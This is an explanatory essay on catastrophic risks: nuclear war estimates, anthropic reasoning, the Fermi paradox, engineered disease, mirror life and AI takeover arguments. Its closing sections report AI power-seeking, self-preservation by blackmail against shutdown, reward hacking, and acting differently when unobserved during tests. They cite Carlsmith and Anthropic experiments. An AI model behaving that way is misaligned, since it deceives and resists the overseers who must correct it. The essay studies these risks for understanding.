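A list of near misses tells us more about the risk of nuclear war than a count of years without one only if someone can judge how close each incident came. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars, including the one that did, the Second World War. If the other 59 were independent and equally dangerous, the fact that none led to nuclear war would be compatible with a chance of up to about 5 per cent for each. They happened at a rate of about 0.8 a year, so the upper limit is roughly 4 per cent a year, which is no lower than the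 limit from simply counting years. Experts disagree about how close the incidents came. Baum and colleagues cite one study that finds many of them came quite close to war, and another that finds none since 1945 did.

They also describe a 2008 estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who broke one route to war into steps. He considered only a Russian-American crisis like the one over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers:

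- the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis (0.06)
- the chance that such an event becomes a crisis (0.33)
- the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon (0.1 to 0.5)
- the chance that this grows into a full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5)

The result is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, or between about 2 and 39 per cent over a century. Both ends fit the record comfortably.

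Hellman based the first two numbers on very few historical events. He counted three possible starting events, of which only the Cuban crisis became a crisis of that kind. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there might have been one such event, or five. The last two numbers are guesses, because no crisis of this kind has reached those steps.

Baum and colleagues' own model covers 14 routes to nuclear war. In some, a state knowingly strikes first, for example when a conventional war escalates. In the others, a state wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack, perhaps because of a false alarm or a terrorist bomb. Baum and colleagues decline to calculate the total risk because that would take "considerable guesswork". Hellman's figure covers only one of these routes, so the risk from all of them together should be higher than the risk from that one.

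### The anthropic shadow

People can only look back on a history that they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes the past look safer than it was. They imagined a volcanic eruption that humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, with a 50 per cent chance of one every million years. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption in that time. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Anybody who took one in 11 for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

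The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history if nobody could survive the disaster. They were mainly considering natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions, for which scientists rely heavily on traces left on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth, such as a telescope survey of nearby asteroids, largely avoids the problem.

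The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if the chance of an eruption were known to be one half. Real survivors don't know the chance and have to estimate it from what they see. Their long survival is evidence that the chance is low, and Thomas argues that this cancels the supposed bias.

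An example with two kinds of planet shows how. On a million dangerous planets, the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, and on a million safer ones it is one in 11. On either kind, people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods the numbers are roughly these:

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
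| Still inhabited | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 540 | 38,600 |

Hardly any dangerous planets are still inhabited, though a record of one eruption in 11 periods is common among those that are, as Ćirković and colleagues would expect. People who find this record in their rocks are therefore about 70 times as likely to be living on a safer planet as on a dangerous one, and one in 11 is a good estimate of their chance of an eruption in each period.

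This result depends on comparing planets of both kinds. Suppose instead that every planet in a vast universe has the same unknown chance of an eruption. There would be survivors somewhere whether that chance was high or low. If it was high, 39 per cent of survivors would have this record, against 10 per cent if it was lower. Someone who reasoned only as a typical survivor would therefore favour the higher chance.

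Thomas rejects that reasoning. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and is in no danger from its volcanoes. The Martian would surely treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth know everything relevant that the Martian knows, so they should draw the same conclusion. Thomas accepts that philosophers disagree about what one can infer from one's own existence, but his position is more convincing than the alternative, under which even estimating a coin's bias could depend on how many people would exist if it landed heads.

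If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to check their upper bound on natural extinction risk for this bias, and Tegmark and Bostrom could have set a stronger bound on vacuum decay. Their method, designed to avoid the bias, ruled out an average gap between such events of less than 2.5 billion years, at 95 per cent confidence. Using the age of the universe directly would have raised that minimum to about 4.5 billion years.

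For nuclear war the dispute matters much less, because a war would probably leave many witnesses. Even in the worst of the famine estimates, more than a billion people still had food. If the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was 50 per cent, and humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving one, then by Ćirković and colleagues' formula the selection effect would make that 50 per cent look like 49.7 per cent. The effect is larger if one counts people instead of worlds. If only one person in five would be alive after the war, the 50 per cent would look like 17 per cent. Baum and colleagues raise a concern of this sort, though Thomas's reply would also apply to it.

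A disaster that kills everybody leaves nobody to find it in the record. Thomas's argument implies that a long record without such a disaster is still reassuring, but we have no long record with engineered diseases or advanced AI.

### The silent sky

If astronomers could find other civilisations, we would have more cases to study than our own. Nobody has seen a sign of one, even though there are so many stars that one might expect plenty, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) reasoned that something must make it extremely unlikely for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. He called that obstacle the Great Filter and asked how much of it humanity has already passed.

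Suppose 10^20 planets have had the chance to produce a spreading civilisation and none has. The chance of completing every step, from the first living cell to settling other stars, is then probably not much more than 1 in 10^20. If only one planet in 10^19 gets as far as we have, our chance of completing the remaining steps could still be as high as one in ten. But if getting this far is easy, almost every civilisation that does so must later fail to spread. That is why Hanson thought evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. In an online message, Hanson (1996) put our chance of ever spreading at 1 in 10^20 if the filter lies ahead. But a civilisation could fail to spread without going extinct, since travel between stars might be too difficult.

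*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions from Bostrom for a technology to be the filter. Virtually all advanced civilisations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to existential disaster. A small yearly risk could meet the second condition if it never ended. If a million people could each destroy their civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all such civilisations would be gone within about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would remain after 56,000 years. These figures assume that the risk stays that high throughout, but a civilisation might escape by learning to defend itself or spreading to other planets.

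In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that the filter is AI. He expects civilisations to develop superintelligent AI well before they can live independently on several planets. Military AI might then set off a nuclear war, or a superintelligent system might eliminate its makers. Garrett suggests that technical civilisations therefore last only 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. Under optimistic assumptions, one arises about every 100 years, so only one or two would exist at any moment, and radio searches could easily miss them.

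Garrett's figures explain the lack of radio signals better than they explain why nobody has settled the galaxy. They imply one new civilisation every hundred years. If that rate had held for ten billion years, there would have been 100 million civilisations, and if AI destroyed all but one in a million, 100 would still have survived. AI would have to destroy more than 99.999999 per cent of them for the expected number of survivors to fall below one.

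A disaster in which AI kills its makers would explain why we see no other civilisations only if it also stopped the AI from spreading across the stars. Garrett himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. He suggests that the disaster might destroy the machines along with their makers, but that would have to happen almost every time. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and self-running industry would not send out at least quiet probes.

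There may be much less to explain than Hanson and Garrett assume. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace most of the puzzle to a mistake in handling uncertainty. In their simplest example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10^44.

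But in the example, nobody knows that the factors are all 0.1. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the draws, because a few very low factors are enough to make civilisations extremely rare. The average number of civilisations is still 100, largely because of the draws in which the galaxy is crowded.

They then repeated the exercise with the real Drake equation, using their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. Scientists know so little about how life begins that plausible estimates of its probability could span hundreds of powers of ten. Before taking into account our failure to detect other civilisations, they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking it into account raised the first figure to between 53 and 99.6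 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations they used. Other researchers might choose narrower ranges, but when Sandberg and colleagues combined estimates that other scientists had published, they still found about a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations lowers the typical estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the observations used, but lowers the typical estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

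That could change if biologists learned much more about how life and intelligence arise. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would fail if the uncertainty about those early steps shrank to less than about seven powers of ten. Finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would greatly reduce that uncertainty, because it would suggest that life begins easily. Hanson's warning would then deserve more weight, although the filter could still be a later step that humanity has already passed, such as the evolution of intelligence.

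## Engineered organisms: attack, defence and stopping before the danger exists

Natural diseases have never come close to killing everyone, but we have no long record with engineered ones. To judge that danger, we need to know whether defence can keep up with attack and, if it can't, whether scientists can stop in time. We have some evidence on both points, because people have fought epidemics for centuries and biologists have more than once halted their own work.

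### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it, can change as both sides invest more. People often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled the change in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* using a "contest success function", a formula for the attacker's chance of success given what each side invests. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

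A few soldiers cannot guard a long border. While armies are small, adding troops to both sides mostly helps the invader, who can send more force through the gaps. This advantage ends once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

Software can behave in the same way. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws, both sides search for them equally well, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If each side has a chance *f* of finding any given flaw, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − f(1 − f))^10:

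| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but they rise and fall as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The defender eventually wins only if the weak points are few enough to find and it can repair them. Even then, the danger rises before it falls. If the danger could kill everyone, its peak matters most, because humanity has to survive the peak to benefit from the safer period afterwards.

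### AI-assisted attacks on software

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used programs that let an AI model find and exploit weaknesses in a target's systems with little human direction. Security specialists originally built such tools to test defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

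However, none of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. AI was helping defenders too. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the programmers who maintain the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

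A fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations had left old weaknesses open for years. Installing fixes in a hurry also causes trouble. Johnson notes that American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to result partly from mass patching. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody could yet rely on automated defences. In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading AI models had changed the risk for every organisation.

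The autumn's attacks therefore fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where attackers gain, but the later part, where defenders gain, looks reachable. Once a programmer has written a fix, people can copy it to millions of machines within days at almost no cost, which nobody can do for human bodies.

### Keeping up with a designed disease

A vaccine has to be invented, tested, manufactured and injected into people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but the first approval of a fully tested one, in Britain, still came almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

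Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of people each patient infects, R. The outbreak grows when R is above one and shrinks when it is below one. Suppose R is 3 and each round of infection takes five days. If nothing slowed the disease, it would take 21 rounds, or about 15 weeks, for one case to become as many cases as there are people on Earth. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, because people change their behaviour and fewer people are left to infect. But a new vaccine would still come too late to be the first defence.

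Halving R to 1.5 would stretch the 15 weeks to about nine months, and cutting it by 70 per cent, to 0.9, would make the outbreak die out. Masks, cleaner air and keeping people apart can all reduce R before anyone has identified the germ's weak point. A good respirator filters out an unfamiliar airborne germ as well as a familiar one. Such equipment is the nearest thing in medicine to a defence against every possible attack, and governments can buy it years in advance. If the people who run farms, power stations and waterworks have enough of it, the rest of the population can stay at home for longer.

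In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue that AI scales up biological attack much faster than defence, because AI tools can improve at the pace of computing while physical infrastructure cannot. This is a reasonable concern about vaccine factories, but an attacker also has physical work to do that doesn't speed up with computing, and an existing stockpile doesn't need to grow as fast as the threat. Their plan is to delay attacks, detect them early, withstand them and then combat the disease. They consider today's defences inadequate but think the problem can be solved.

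Detecting an outbreak earlier leaves more time to respond to it. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) use the Covid-19 pandemic to identify failures in existing monitoring systems, and propose monitoring continuously for new outbreaks. They also want governments to get better at tracing an attack to its source. As the title suggests, a country that can withstand an attack may discourage one. Deterrence should work better on a government, which has something to lose, than on someone willing to lose everything to destroy civilisation.

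*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), written after scientists had used AI to produce new viruses, argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons have been shown to work. Defenders can't count on learning what they lack from a small first attack.

### Why killing everyone is much harder than killing very many

A disease that infected every person on Earth and killed 99.9 per cent of them would leave eight million alive. By Rodriguez's estimates, extinction doesn't become more likely than not until the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. To reach that range, a disease would have to kill at least 99.999 per cent of humanity, and the survivors would include everyone it never infected.

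Natural diseases face several obstacles to causing human extinction. People differ genetically, so some usually survive an infection that kills most others. A disease that kills quickly also has less time to spread. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control wild rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus. The surviving rabbits also bred more resistant young, and Australia still has many rabbits.

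Isolation also helps. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease. About a fifth of the population died in neighbouring Western Samoa, which had let an infected ship dock.

Someone designing a disease could try to overcome these obstacles, so the obstacles are weaker evidence about an engineered pandemic than about a natural one. Disease has also driven animals extinct. Biologists think chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians, has wiped out about 90 species. The fungus survives in water and infects hundreds of species, some of which tolerate it. It can therefore keep killing members of a rare species even when too few are left to infect each other.

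A germ that depends on people to carry it would probably leave survivors, even if it killed more people than any disaster in history. Anyone who claims that an organism could cause human extinction should explain how it would reach people who have isolated themselves. Most engineered diseases have no obvious way to do so, though bacteria that could live in soil and water might.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

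In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment until they could meet to discuss the risks. No law enforced the pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

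About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume, under rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and restricted entry. Many also required "biological containment", the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone a few experiments, including some with genes from highly dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines along these lines in 1976.

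The epidemics that people feared never came. The institutes began relaxing their rules within about three years, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by recombinant bacteria. Biologists worldwide now use the technique every day.

The caution was probably unnecessary for most of the experiments in question. The good record continued after the rules were relaxed and the work spread to thousands of laboratories and factories, which suggests that the rules had not been holding back a real danger. Safety tests also suggested that the fear was exaggerated. In one, published in 1979, laboratory bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake.

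The pause may still have been the right decision. Nobody knew in 1974 whether the research was dangerous, and waiting seven months did little harm compared with an epidemic, although the guidelines slowed some work for several years more. It also helped that the rules were graded, so scientists could loosen them piece by piece as evidence came in. A permanent ban would have blocked recombinant insulin, the modern hepatitis B vaccine and many other medicines to prevent a danger that probably never existed.

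The good record is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because laboratories did few of them and took more care when they did. The scientists at Asilomar also did not deal with biological weapons. In the same years the Soviet Union was setting up a huge secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, although it had signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons. A voluntary pause by scientists who publish their work could not have stopped that programme.

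### Mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. "Mirror life" would be an organism in which all of these molecules were reversed.

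Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some individual molecules. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that these molecules might lead to more effective medicines. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking mirror molecules down, so a mirror drug could last longer than an ordinary one.

The same resistance could be disastrous in a mirror bacterium. Its internal chemistry should work as well as an ordinary bacterium's, since every part would be reversed together. The danger would come from its contact with ordinary life, where much depends on molecules fitting each other's shapes. Our immune cells detect many bacteria when bacterial molecules fit receptors on the cells' surface. They also cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells, which help organise a longer-lasting defence. Reversed molecules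 might fit the receptors badly and be very hard to cut.

The natural enemies of bacteria might also fail to control mirror bacteria. Viruses that prey on bacteria rely on the bacterium's machinery to copy them, and reversed machinery could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but struggle to digest them. If so, mirror bacteria could multiply in soil and water with little to keep their numbers down, and infect people, animals and plants.

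In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build mirror life themselves. Two of its members wrote for Think Global Health that such organisms might be possible within 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the remaining steps turn out to be hard. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

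A 300-page technical report accompanied the warning. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, describes the report's view that mirror organisms could spread quickly around the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Quarantine would do little once the bacteria were living in the wild, and wind or migrating birds might carry them to remote islands. Damage to crops and livestock could threaten people who never became infected. These features make mirror life a more plausible extinction risk than a disease that passes only between people.

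### Objections to the warning

The most basic doubt is whether mirror bacteria could feed themselves. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. They could use some nutrients that have no handedness, but ordinary bacteria would compete for these. Bacteria that live by photosynthesis need little else. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would find enough food in many environments, but nobody has shown that they would grow fast enough to spread widely.

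The immune system might also cope better with mirror bacteria than feared. Some of its defences do not depend on handedness, and it can recognise some mirror molecules. The evidence for the danger comes from experiments on separate molecules and from people or animals born with parts of their immune system missing. It shows that losing particular defences can be deadly, but not how a whole body would respond to a mirror bacterium. Researchers in the 1970s could test the risks of recombinant DNA on weakened bacteria, but the most direct test here would require making a mirror bacterium.

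Even if mirror bacteria flourished, some people would probably survive. Some antibiotics have no handedness, so they should also work on mirror bacteria, and people could filter their air and water. Protecting forests and farmland would be much harder. The step from ecological disaster to human extinction remains the least certain part of the argument.

These doubts lower the estimated danger, but they would have to lower it a great deal to justify building the organism. Suppose a sceptic gives a one-in-five chance that an escaped mirror bacterium would thrive in the wild and, if it did, a one-in-five chance that immune systems would fail to control it. The chance of both is 4 per cent, which is far too high for an experiment that meets few known needs.

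A stronger objection is that a ban would be premature and too broad. Mirror molecules have medical promise, and rules meant to prevent mirror organisms could easily hamper the chemistry that produces drugs. Much of the discussion since 2024 has been about which work to restrict.

### What scientists and governments decided

In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar meeting, scientists met there again and discussed mirror life. The Pasteur Institute in Paris hosted a conference on it in June. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Ireland reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist who works on building simple cells, told *Nature* that almost everyone agreed that making mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland adds that preventing it is proving difficult. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should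 We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, found some scientists still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

The United States adopted a partial measure on 20 July 2026, when the White House science office approved a policy on high-risk biology, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The policy forbids federal funding for several kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives organisms harmful new properties, and its text includes creating mirror organisms among them. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and regulations, explains that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work. Such a ban would need new legislation.

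The policy has drawn criticism for its effect on other research. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 will remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, fears that the policy will discourage research on infectious disease in general. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the vague wording could make it either too strict or too lax. The article also reports that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and that scientists were divided over a ban.

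In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still said that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years. So nobody has yet had to give up an organism they were close to being able to make.

### What made restraint feasible

The cost of restraint is what people lose by not going ahead. It helps to explain why biologists could agree so quickly about mirror life but still argue about research on existing germs:

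| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life in 2024 | Research on dangerous germs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone could do it | None | 10 to 30 years | None |
| Laboratories able to do it | Few, but increasing | None | Many |
| Cost of stopping | Small for a short pause, very large for a permanent ban | Small, if work on mirror molecules continues | Possibly treatments and knowledge of disease |
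| Result | A pause, then graded rules | Wide agreement against creation, but no general legal ban | A disputed ban on US federal funding |

The years of lead time may have mattered most for mirror life. The warning came before companies had products to protect or governments had weapons programmes to defend, and people among those best able to build the organism asked others not to. A mirror bacterium would also make a poor weapon for any state that wanted to survive, because the state could not keep the bacteria away from its own people and crops. Developers of a more profitable or militarily useful technology would be under much more pressure to continue.

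Restraint is easy while no laboratory is able to make a dangerous organism. As tools improve, more laboratories will be able to try, and a few careful research groups cannot ensure that all the others hold back. The chance that at least one goes ahead rises with the number that can. AI could also shorten the time before laboratories gain this ability by helping researchers through the difficult steps.

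Governments could restrict the steps that lead towards a mirror cell as well as the cell itself. Some scientists have discussed stopping before anyone builds a complete mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. This would leave a wide gap between permitted research and a living organism, but it would also rule out machinery that might make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce. Stopping later would preserve more of that medical benefit but leave more laboratories close to being able to build a mirror cell.

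## How artificial intelligence could end or disempower humanity

Unlike a mirror bacterium, an AI system could plan. Some researchers worry that people will build AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and then lose control of them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) compares this with an accident at a nuclear plant. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable AI system might resist attempts to regain control of it.

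AI could also do permanent damage while obeying its owners. The owners might use it to kill or take power, or they might gradually stop needing other people.

### From useful planner to loss of control

Carlsmith sets out the main argument in six premises. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the years up to 2070:

1. People become able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.
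2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power like this, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
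6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

His own estimates for the six multiply to about 5 per cent, though he later raised his overall figure to more than 10.

Anyone running a company or a research programme has to work out which actions would produce which results, and would pay well for an AI system that did this better. In 2021 Carlsmith thought groups of narrower systems might do the work instead, with one predicting a company's earnings, another proposing plans and a third checking that the plans were legal. That possibility matters less now that AI companies sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

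Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It differs from incompetence, as an employee who steals differs from one who gives a bad presentation. Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid but has slightly wrong aims, so that in certain storms it supplies only one of two towns. That could do real harm, but nothing in the example suggests that the system would stop engineers from fixing it.

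Misalignment becomes far more dangerous when power would help a system achieve its aims. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them and to prevent people from switching it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw a simple version when it trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but the hiders learned to take the blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them.

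One objection is that many clever people have little desire for power. Carlsmith replies that for most people, gaining power takes too much effort to be worth pursuing. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system much more capable than its rivals would more often be able to gain power with little effort. He still considers instrumental convergence one of the parts of the argument most likely to be misleading, because training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, even when it would help them.

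Few companies would knowingly release a system that was about to turn on them, so the argument also needs an explanation of how one could be released. Developers might wrongly believe the system is safe. If they punish it for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can catch, and a system that aims to gain power later has a reason to behave well during testing. Developers might also release a system despite doubts about its safety, because a company that holds back a profitable system can lose business to one that takes the risk.

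Damage of $1 trillion, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of ending human control. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and thinks people may well respond in time. But more capable systems are better at predicting what would get them caught, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. People can also understand a warning and fail to act on it. For example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the climate is still warming. Humans could also lose control without a single AI system taking over the world, just as humans collectively control the future of chimpanzees though no one person rules them.

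The loss of human power might not be a catastrophe if the AI systems went on to create a good future. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with them may be right, but he wants people to have time to understand what is at stake before they choose it.

Breaking an argument into many premises can make a danger look smaller than it is. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 26 per cent. It rises to 74 per cent if the six things are instead required for safety. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticises Carlsmith for asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it could reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made a similar objection.

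### Why some people expect catastrophe by default

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, think a safe outcome would need a special explanation. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Lawfare quotes them as claiming that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On its website, MIRI calls human extinction "the expected outcome".

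Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how modern AI models are made. Engineers arrange billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them until the model's answers score well, so the two describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". The process rewards useful behaviour, but it does not let engineers choose or read the aims behind it. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, yet produced people who use contraception and enjoy sweeteners with no food value.

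One argument is that a superintelligence would probably end up with strange aims, and that keeping people alive would be the best way to serve hardly any of them. People use land and energy, and they might build a rival superintelligence. A system much better than humans at strategy and invention would win any conflict with them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a system able to defeat humanity failed, people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

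Where Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods practically guarantee disaster. They argue convincingly that developers who cannot read a system's aims cannot know that those aims are safe. Their case is weaker for the next step, that aims somewhat different from the intended ones would leave no room for people. The comparison with evolution does not settle this, because evolution has no purpose and involves no inspection of results, whereas developers can examine a model and retrain it. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that their book does not fully explain some of its premises.

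### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but rejects the claim that it is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published in January, he asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to act ten times faster than other countries. He would worry about five things:

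- The country might have hostile aims of its own.
- It might follow orders, and so help terrorists cause much more destruction.
- A dictator or a rogue company might control it and use it to dominate the world.
- It might trade peacefully but cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
- The rapid changes it brought about might destabilise the world in other ways.

Amodei describes a familiar argument for how AI could develop hostile aims. Developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing software or designing drugs. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from humanity. He thinks people who treat this as settled mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". The argument depends on a model single-mindedly pursuing one goal by whatever means work,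 but Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically messier. They pick up many humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training seems mainly to select among those characters.

Amodei makes a milder claim. Models already behave in many strange and unwanted ways, and he argues that some of this behaviour will be persistent and focused, and some of it destructive. He therefore considers the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger", without needing to say exactly how the disaster would unfold. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players.

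He supports this with experiments on Claude, Anthropic's own model. In one, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The problem went away when the researchers instead told it to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks. In another experiment, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee who controlled the shutdown. Models from other leading companies often did the same.

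Some critics say that such experiments entrap the models. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will notice only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Testing before release may also miss bad behaviour. One version of Claude recognised during some safety checks that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

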